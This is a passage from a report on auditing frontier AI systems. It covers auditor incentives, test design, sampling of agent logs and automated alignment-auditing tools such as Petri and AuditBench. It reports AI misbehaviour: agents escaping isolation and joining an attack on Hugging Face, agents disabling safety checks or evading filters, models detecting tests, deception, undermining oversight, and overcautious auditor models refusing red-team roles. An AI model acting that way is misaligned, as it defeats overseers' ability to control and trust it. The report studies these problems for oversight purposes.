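People also disagree about AI outputs. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in Google's Gemini models. Average kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.31 across all five raters on the answers they had all rated. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.71 for a group of three main raters. Raters agreed moderately about whether an answer was sycophantic but poorly about how sycophantic it was.

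AI graders are no more consistent. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three language models score the same transcripts independently. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests to 0.75 for sycophancy. On harmful compliance, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Kimi K3 and the third model, MiniMax M2.5, was 0.60. An auditor's choice of grader could therefore affect which transcripts look worst.

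Low agreement doesn't always mean somebody did poor work. *CUAAudit* (2026), which compares AI models as judges of whether other AI agents finished their tasks, points out that the evidence may be ambiguous or the judges may be making different unstated assumptions. The raters in all these studies received the same items, whereas two real auditors would choose their own interviews and log samples, so they would probably agree less often.

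### Audits of online platforms in the European Union

The closest comparison outside frontier AI is probably the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Large accounting firms carried out many of the early ones. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares four reports from the first round, about 180 pages in total, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. It examines how auditors checked technical duties, such as the requirement to give users some control over the software that recommends content to them.

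*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) looks at how auditors chose their samples and found large differences in what they disclosed:

- Snapchat's report gives a materiality threshold of 95% and an actual or projected error margin of 5%.
- EY's reports all have a section on sampling, but don't explain which attributes the auditors checked or which audit criterion each attribute relates to.
- Deloitte, which audited LinkedIn and Zalando, used both statistical samples and samples based on the auditor's judgement, but its reports don't explain when it used which.

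A reader therefore can't tell whether a pass from one firm means the same as a pass from another. Both papers compare reports on different platforms, so they can't show whether two firms would have reached different conclusions about the same platform.

These auditors had a single law to audit against and long experience of assurance work, yet their reports were hard to compare. AI auditors have less settled criteria, so their reports are likely to vary at least as much unless someone standardises what they must disclose about samples and thresholds.

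### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants had to have a yearly audit, but they chose and paid their own auditors. The average reported price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees. For most plants, this was well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

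The sample included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The median visit came ten days after the auditor's.
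4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of readings above the limit, while the repeat visits found 59%.

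Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' readings** | 73% | 39% |
| **Repeat readings** | 19% | 14% |

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the new system. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

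The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they hadn't randomised that change.

The results also show why agreement between auditors isn't enough to show that they are right. If two auditors each invented particle readings and reported 93% of them as compliant, they would agree about 87% of the time by chance, and both would often be wrong. Somebody has to compare their findings with better evidence.

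That comparison is harder in AI. An auditor can measure a plant's emissions, and a second visit within two weeks can check the reading fairly well. A second AI auditor can rerun the 400 prohibited tasks on a preserved version of the system, but has no instrument to measure whether a safety case is convincing. The experiment therefore supports changing how AI auditors are chosen, paid and checked, mainly for findings that a second auditor can test. It provides less evidence about honest disagreements over judgement.

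### Would competing auditors favour speed and cost?

Some proposals rely on a market of licensed AI auditors. In the version that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom supports, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations. AI developers can choose whether to join. Those that do must get certified by one of these organisations, and they gain partial protection from liability. An organisation that fails to ensure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

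In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), Scholl objects that developers will choose auditors who are quick and cheap, as long as they meet the government's minimum, so an auditor who does more will lose business. Customers may not push developers toward stricter auditors, because they would not bear all the harm from a disaster, and some may see light oversight as a sign that a company puts product features first.

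His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an employee at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Refusing the work, however, would have lost them market share immediately.

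Supporters of a licensed market have several replies. According to Scholl, Freedman believes that independent verifiers could keep factual questions about safety separate from political decisions about what to require. Competition is also supposed to reward verifiers who find better ways to measure safety. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system in which the private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that a broad pool of auditors brings in more kinds of expertise and more varied methods, and avoids dependence on a single organisation. But they agree that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

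The threat of losing a licence deters auditors only if someone discovers poor work soon enough. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off auditors for false reports, but auditors still filed them. Rare catastrophes are an even worse way to detect poor work, because a careless AI auditor might work for years before one occurred.

Scholl, however, seems to overstate his objection to assigning auditors at random, which is that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. In Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for individual plants, but they competed for accuracy bonuses, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. AI auditors could compete in the same way wherever somebody can measure their accuracy.

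### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB in US accounting. A government would approve its standards. The body would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations.

At present, an AI company can choose an assessor without any such check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

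The PCAOB's record shows what inspections can reveal. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest accounting firms, the combined rates have changed a great deal, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for the latest year, Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

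| Inspection year | Deficient audits |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. Two smaller firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had rates of 33% and 34%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports an even higher rate for audits of brokerage firms, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025.

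These rates don't measure how often two auditors would disagree about a company's accounts. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were materially wrong. The auditor may have reached the right conclusion on too little evidence. The rates also don't fully describe a firm's work, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), though the Center represents the audit industry.

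The latest fall may also reflect a change in the inspector rather than in the auditors. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, calls the results implausible. EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three in a single year. Kramer estimates that random variation would produce such a fall 1 time in 6,000. If the recent trend had continued, the four firms' combined deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%.

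Kramer thinks political pressure may have made the PCAOB more lenient. The US securities regulator had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and the reports on the four firms were dated up to nine weeks apart, which could mean some firms had successfully challenged draft findings. He admits this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms may instead have improved, or the PCAOB may have picked different kinds of audits to inspect.

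An AI oversight body would face similar pressure, with fewer companies and perhaps more money at stake. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding, board members appointed by more than one government, and significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. It should also publish how it selects audits and any changes to its rating rules, so that readers can interpret a sudden improvement. In accounting, US law keeps much of this kind of information secret. The PCAOB can't publish criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

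The PCAOB also inspects against detailed standards that the whole profession knows. An AI inspector could already check whether an audit file supports the audit's conclusions, but would find it harder to call an audit deficient where the field has no agreed criteria.

### Blind re-performance, assigned auditors and pooled payment

Re-performing an audit can uncover evidence that the first auditor never collected and that an inspector who only reads the audit file may miss. A second auditor who has seen the first auditor's verdicts may be drawn towards them. If the second auditor works without knowing those verdicts, the two sets of findings can be used to calculate kappa.

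Frontier AI has so few developers that re-performing 20% of audits might mean one audit a year. Re-performing a random part of every audit would be more useful. Suppose an auditor wrongly passed eight of 50 controls. A second auditor who rechecked ten at random would have about an 86% chance of picking at least one of the eight. If the first auditor had wrongly passed only two, the chance would be about 36%. The second auditor would also have to recognise the error. To find evidence that the first auditor had missed, they would need new samples and interviews as well as the old file.

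Assigning auditors would directly prevent opinion shopping, because the company couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. But it requires a large enough pool of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and a biosecurity specialist can't simply take over an audit of hacking risks. An oversight body would have to draw at random from auditors with the right expertise and no conflict of interest, and for some subjects there might be only one or two.

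Pooled payment would remove the direct financial link between the auditor and the company. The money could come from a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, could also pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

The remedies also depend on one another. A central fund achieves little if the company still picks the auditor, because lenient auditors will keep getting the work. An assigned auditor can still skip tests if the fee is too low to cover them. An auditor whose work is never rechecked could accept a side payment from the company. For AI audits, the fund would have to set different fees for different assurance levels.

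## How much of the method should be fixed in advance?

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest has to choose which tests to run and how to run them. A standard can fix those choices in advance for every audit, or leave them to the auditor. For the 5% claim, a strict standard might specify the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the grading rule. A loose one might require only enough evidence to show whether the safeguards work.

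### The case for a fixed method

If two auditors each test a different company's system using the same method and the same prohibited tasks, and one system completes 2% of the tasks while the other completes 8%, the difference probably comes from the systems. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field lacks technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

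A fixed method also makes auditors easier to supervise. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether an auditor ran all 400 tasks and applied the required grading rule. Judging whether the auditor chose a sensible set of tasks takes much more expertise, and two inspectors may disagree.

Finally, a fixed method stops an auditor from making convenient choices after seeing the results. In the 5% case, the auditor had to decide whether the six half-finished transcripts counted, and whether to leave out the 20 crashed tasks or treat them as not completed. These two decisions allow four results:

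| | Crashed tasks left out | Crashed tasks treated as not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Half-finished transcripts not counted** | 15 of 380 (3.9%) | 15 of 400 (3.75%) |
| **Half-finished transcripts counted** | 21 of 380 (5.5%) | 21 of 400 (5.25%) |

Two of these results support the company's claim and two refute it. An auditor who wanted a particular verdict could reach it without fabricating anything, and an honest auditor might drift towards one without noticing. Written rules would allow only one of the four results. They would also make opinion shopping less worthwhile, because a lenient auditor would have fewer decisions to make in the company's favour.

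### The case for an open method

A fixed test can go out of date quickly. In eight months, frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the 731 programming tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro to solving 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If a committee wrote such a test into a formal standard, the test might be nearly useless by the time the standard took effect.

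Companies can also prepare for a test they know. A statistic tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law after the economist who formulated it in the 1970s. A low score on the 400 tasks may be a good sign of strong safeguards as long as nothing depends on it. Once the company needs a score below 5% to release a product, its engineers will look at the 15 tasks the system completed and train it to refuse those. The score may then fall to zero while the system still completes just as many requests from real users, who word them differently. The engineers needn't have meant to cheat, since fixing known failures is part of their job.

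Keeping the test secret helps. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on its own data, as Kelley reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Developers don't see the data beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But if the model runs on the company's own servers during the test, the company can often record the questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting "canary" data in the test, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test.

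Secrecy doesn't help auditors find risks that nobody thought to list. In a letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared general-purpose AI with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a standard can specify in advance what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and people may discover its abilities only by using it. Auditors limited to a list of tests will miss whatever it leaves out. NPR points out that outside evaluators are useful partly because they think of new ways to probe a system, and a fully fixed method would keep them from trying those ideas.

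### How SWE-bench Verified expired

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, went from trusted to discredited in 18 months. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. Automated tests hidden from the model then check that the bug is gone and everything else still works.

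OpenAI created the set in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. AI developers widely reported their scores on it. By early 2026, however, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what it found. The company picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

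- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI also checked for contamination, which occurs when models have seen the problems or their solutions during training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this from the problem's ID alone.

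Contamination can hide the flaws in a test. If a test requires an arbitrary function name that the problem doesn't mention, a model can't guess the name but can still pass by remembering it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a detail from the project's later release notes.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. OpenAI didn't review the other 362, where tests that are too easy to pass would be more likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI also competes with the makers of two of the three models, although it was criticising a benchmark it had created. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

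Suppose a regulator had written this benchmark into an audit rule in late 2024, so that any model that solved at least 85% of the problems counted as a highly capable autonomous programmer and its developer needed extra safeguards. The rule might have worked well at first, since OpenAI considers the early scores a strong signal of progress. But if skill alone can't solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest score a model could get without remembering solutions is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The rule would then have missed even an exceptionally able model that had no memory of the solutions, and it could have flagged a weaker one that remembered enough of them.

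Auditors would have had to keep reporting the score after February 2026, until the regulator changed the rule. The obvious replacement was SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended at the time. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others passed incomplete fixes.

The rule wouldn't even have guaranteed comparable scores, because a benchmark's name doesn't specify the harness. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems. It also significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its own scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

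### Rules and principles in accounting

A rules-based standard specifies what to do in particular cases, often with numerical limits, for example "Run these 400 tasks once and fail the system if it completes 20 or more." A principles-based standard sets an objective, such as "Obtain enough evidence that the safeguards withstand the attacks users are likely to try," and leaves people to judge how to meet it.

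Accountants have argued about the choice for decades, often using leases as the example. Under the old US rules, a company had to record a lease as if it had bought the asset, with a matching debt, if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A company could avoid showing the debt by arranging a lease at 89%. The international standard of the time instead required this treatment if the lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership.

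*Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) covers 515 attempts by clients to manipulate their reported profits, as described by 253 auditors from one large firm. Where a standard was precise, managers were more likely to design transactions around it, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the result. In the experiments in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011), people who prepare company accounts reported less aggressively under a less precise standard.

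Detailed rules therefore have a mixed effect on consistency. Two auditors who apply a 90% rule to the same lease will probably agree. But the rule also makes them treat nearly identical leases, at 89% and 91%, differently, so the accounts of two similar companies may look less alike than they should. A principle can avoid this only if auditors judge in similar ways, and a survey of auditors' recollections can't show how often they do. Detailed standards don't guarantee consistent audit quality either, since the deficiency rates in the PCAOB's inspections differ widely.

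A 5% limit on prohibited tasks would give companies the same incentive as the 90% limit on leases. A company whose system scores 5.2% has a strong reason to adjust the system until it scores 4.9%, whether or not the change makes anyone safer.

### Pre-registered tests and open exploration

Auditors can choose their own methods without tailoring them to the result, as long as they choose before they know any results. Scientists commonly do this through pre-registration, in which they record their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits because it distinguishes a real test of a claim from an explanation made up afterwards.

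For the 5% claim, the auditor would write down which system to test, which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow, what "completes" means and how to treat crashes. A third party would keep a dated copy. Publishing the plan before the test would help the company prepare, so the auditor could publish only a hash of the plan and release the text afterward. Anyone could then check that the text matches the hash.

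Pre-registration doesn't improve a bad test, and even a good plan may need changing. If the harness crashes on long tasks, for example, following the plan exactly could make the result worse. The auditor should be free to depart from the plan, but should record every departure in the audit file with the reason. Where possible, the report should give the result under both the original and the revised method. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, similarly calls for AI evaluators to explain their choices in more detail than evaluators in other fields may need to. An oversight body would still have to read the explanations, since an auditor could cite "technical reasons" for almost any change.

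Auditors can't plan for everything they will find, so they also need time to explore. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's work, from open-ended ones, in which outsiders apply their own methods. An auditor might do both but has to report them separately, because they support different conclusions.

Suppose that after 300 attempts an auditor finds wording that makes the system write working malware. This proves that the safeguards can fail, even if the auditor didn't pre-register the method. But it doesn't show how often they fail, because the auditor kept changing the wording until something worked. To measure that, the auditor would fix the wording and choose new tasks before running another test.

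### A common core with changeable techniques

A standard can also fix the goal and the grading but leave the prompts and tools open, so that auditors can use a better attack as soon as somebody invents one. But a skilled auditor will then find more failures than an unskilled one, so a company might look safer only because its auditor was less skilled.

To limit this problem, every audit could include a common core of tests. An auditor might run the same 300 tasks at every company and choose another 100 to suit each system. Readers would use the 300 to compare companies and the 100 to learn about each company's weaknesses. The company wouldn't know the 100 in advance, so if its system did well on the core and badly on the rest, the company may have prepared for the core tasks, although the auditor might also have chosen harder tasks for the rest.

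The core also has to change, so readers need to know which version an auditor used. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar approach emerging in uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The solutions they report from interviews with 16 practitioners include standard task libraries and numbered versions of the evaluation software. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose standardising these studies through general principles of validity and a further principle on transparency, repeatability and verification. NIST has also drafted guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February.

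### Replacing a test without losing comparability

When auditors replace a test, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a time. Suppose they replace one set of 400 prohibited tasks with another, and give both sets to the same four systems:

| System | Completed on old test | Completed on new test |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2% | 4% |
| **B** | 3% | 6% |
| **C** | 4% | 8% |
| **D** | 5% | 10% |

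The systems complete twice the share of tasks on the new test, so a limit of 5% on the old test corresponds to 10% on the new one. If a fifth system scores 7% on the new test a year later, the auditor can estimate that it would have scored about 3.5% on the old one. Without the overlap, readers might see system C go from 4% to 8% and wrongly conclude that its safeguards had weakened.

The conversion would be uncertain even with these results, and real results would be less tidy. If each system attempts each task once, and all the results are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. The new equivalent of the 5% limit could then be from 7.3% to 13.7%. Ten attempts at each task would narrow the range to about 9% to 11%. Auditors could also keep some old tasks in the new set, or match tasks by difficulty. NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026)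 uses statistical models that estimate how difficult each test item is.

The conversion fails if the old and new tests stop measuring the same thing. Suppose one company's system has trained on leaked copies of the old tasks and scores 1% on the old test but 9% on the new one. Using the ratio of two, the auditors would have predicted only 2%. The conversion also fails if the new test involves web browsing and later systems browse much better than systems A to D. If all four systems had scored zero on the old test, the auditors couldn't calculate a ratio.

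An overlap also carries over the old test's errors. If auditors had used SWE-bench Verified scores to set a limit on SWE-bench Pro, the new limit would have depended partly on how much of the old test each model had memorized. The overlap therefore has to start while the old test still works, but auditors may not notice in time that it has stopped working. Their best alternative is to run the new test on preserved versions of the older systems, which lets them compare results directly without converting scores. If the companies haven't kept those versions, the auditors have to start a new series and state that earlier results aren't comparable.

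### How prescriptive should a standard be?

Brundage and colleagues would standardise the steps of an audit and the criteria for sufficient evidence, but let auditors choose the metrics, the elicitation methods and what counts as success or failure. Auditors could also widen the scope, since a narrow one lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. In return, they would have to follow established best practice and tell an oversight body what methods they used. Setting criteria in advance conflicts somewhat with letting each auditor define success, but pre-registration can reduce the conflict by making the auditor commit to a definition before testing starts.

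The Frontier Model Forum wants the field to standardise how assessors conduct, document and report their work, and to develop shared benchmarks. For now, it describes its members' practices without prescribing any, and leaves developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In its letter to NIST, it asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to the planned testing standard.

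NIST proposes the least prescriptive approach. Its outline would define terms, help organisations set objectives and require good documentation. It would not recommend particular methods, because the field is changing too fast, but an appendix would list common ones and their weaknesses. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which helps organisations build their own evaluations, likewise fixes a four-stage process but not the tests.

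The testing standard is also far from finished. In July 2026 NIST still listed it as an outline, and Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes a team writing the actual text. NIST will then pass its draft to a US committee, which may propose it to the international standards bodies, and they can change it.

All three leave the choice of technique open, but they give it to different people. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues lets the auditor choose. The Forum's approach lets the developer decide when to bring in an outsider and how deeply the outsider looks. NIST's framework is for any organisation that tests AI, including a developer testing its own product. A developer that chose the tests for its own audit could pick the ones its system was likely to pass.

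## Can audits cover more without becoming shallower?

An auditor has time to test only part of what a company runs. Brundage and colleagues point out that a leading AI developer has several saved versions of each model, internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. In the 5% case, the 400 tasks cover only one of these systems.

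AI agents give auditors more to check. A chat may fill a page or two, but the log of an agent's work can run to millions of tokens. Agents can also work together, and agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group, which an auditor who tests only one agent by itself would miss. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

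### Money and people

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the two higher levels several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty. At those prices, separate AAL-1 audits of 12 systems would cost a company $3.6 million to $7.2 million, and none of them would examine how the systems interact.

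Leading developers can afford audits that are both broad and deep, but the field has only a few hundred full-time specialists, and a single audit may need several kinds of specialist. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do some of the work. They also warn that auditors may decline to audit the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. Automation could make each audit cheaper, though auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

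### What a random sample misses

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent logs, and some contain a fault, such as an agent switching off a safety check. An auditor reads n of them, chosen at random. If a fraction p of the logs are faulty and the reviewer recognises a fraction r of the faults, the chance of finding none is about

(1 − rp)ⁿ

| Faulty logs | Faults the reviewer recognises | Chance that 300 logs reveal none | Logs needed to cut that chance to 5% |
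|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 5% | 300 |
| 1% | 60% | 16% | 500 |
| 0.1% | All | 74% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 84% | 5,000 |

The total number of logs hardly affects how well a sample detects faults, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. A sample of 300 detects a fault present in 1% of logs about as well among 10 million logs as among 100,000. The main difficulty is detecting rare faults. If 0.1% of 10 million logs are faulty, there are 10,000 faulty logs, but an auditor who reads 300 will probably see none of them.

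Even a small sample takes a long time to read when the logs are long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 300 such logs would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. Reading excerpts is faster, but the reviewer will recognise fewer faults.

Random sampling is especially bad at finding faults that are visible only across several logs. For example, one agent might save a harmless-looking file that another agent uses to get past a filter. If 1,000 such pairs exist among the 100,000 logs, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one of the 2,000 logs involved, but the chance that it includes both halves of any pair is under 1%. The auditor can instead pick messages or files at random, rather than logs, and trace each one to the agents that created and used it.

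### Risk-based sampling

Auditors can also focus on logs where faults are most likely or would do the most damage. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 logs come from agents with internet access, and these contain 80 of the 100 faulty logs. An auditor who reads a random 250 of the internet-access logs and 50 of the others has about a 2% chance of finding no fault, compared with 74% for 300 logs drawn at random from the full set. But if all 100 faulty logs are among the other 95,000, the same targeted sample has a 95% chance of finding none.

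The same approach can guide which incidents to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth.

However, risk-based sampling makes companies harder to compare. In the example, the auditor would expect to find about four faults in 300 logs, or 1.3%, which is 13 times the true rate. At a second company with the same true rate, an auditor who sampled at random would most likely find none. A reader who compared the two raw figures would wrongly conclude that the first company was worse.

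Weighting the results can correct for this. Scaling up from four faults in 250 logs gives an estimate of about 80 in the high-risk group of 5,000. If the auditor finds none in the 50 logs sampled from the other group, the estimate for the whole company is 80 in 100,000, or 0.08%. But finding no faults in 50 logs is compatible with a rate as high as 7% in that group. An auditor should therefore report the groups separately, and could add a random sample of the same size at every company for comparison.

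### Automated auditing agents

Software can read far more logs than people can, and it can run thousands of test conversations. Most published work automates one part of an audit, called alignment auditing, which searches for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. This search doesn't establish whether managers followed the company's release policy.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers at Anthropic describe an "investigator" agent that can chat with a model, analyse data and use tools that examine the model's internals. They tested it in a game where it had to discover a specially trained model's hidden goal. It succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

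That is a large improvement, but it is below the 75% or so expected if each of ten independent attempts had a 13% chance of success and only one needed to succeed. The investigators probably missed some of the same things, or the software that combined their findings sometimes failed to select the right answer.

Another of Anthropic's agents builds tests for behaviours that someone has already described. *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software vendor Maxim AI, reports that these tests gave the expected outcome in 88% of runs, with the failures concentrated in three subtle behaviours. The two success rates come from different tasks, but they suggest that current agents are much better at measuring a known problem than at finding an unknown one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic already uses such agents to help audit its own models, including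 Claude 4.

To compare auditing agents on the same cases, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. The agent its researchers tested did best with black-box tools, although tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped. Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against detection made auditing harder. A success rate on AuditBench therefore may not apply to a commercial model, whose faults arose by accident.

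### Petri and its changing scores

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that starts from short written scenarios, called seed instructions. For each one, an auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the model under test. A separate judge model scores the transcript for problems such as deception. In its first trial, with 111 seed instructions and 14 frontier models, Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

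Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) shows that changes to the tool can change the results. Many models detected that Petri was testing them, so the researchers rewrote unrealistic scenarios and added a classifier that rejects implausible messages from the auditor model. For Claude models, signs of test awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new scenarios alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both.

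The rates of most kinds of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. This was probably because the more realistic scenarios made the opportunities for such actions less obvious, so some models missed them. An auditor who compared scores from the old and new versions could mistake this drop for better behaviour.

Anthropic ran the new version with 181 scenarios and two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts for each model under test. Three judge models scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. The researchers warn that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because they depend on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. A fixed limit like the one in the 5% claim would therefore make little sense for a Petri score.

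The comparison also had a conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models with the best results, was one of the judges. The other two judges came from Google and OpenAI, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

An automated auditor must also be willing to act like a criminal to test whether a system will help one. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing automated auditors either refuse to do this or fail to elicit harmful behaviour, so their estimates of catastrophic risk are too optimistic. The paper proposes auditors that play malicious users and draw on real cases of misuse. In the 5% case, a reluctant auditor model could produce a low completion rate even if the safeguards were weak.

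### How METR used AI to investigate the Hugging Face attack

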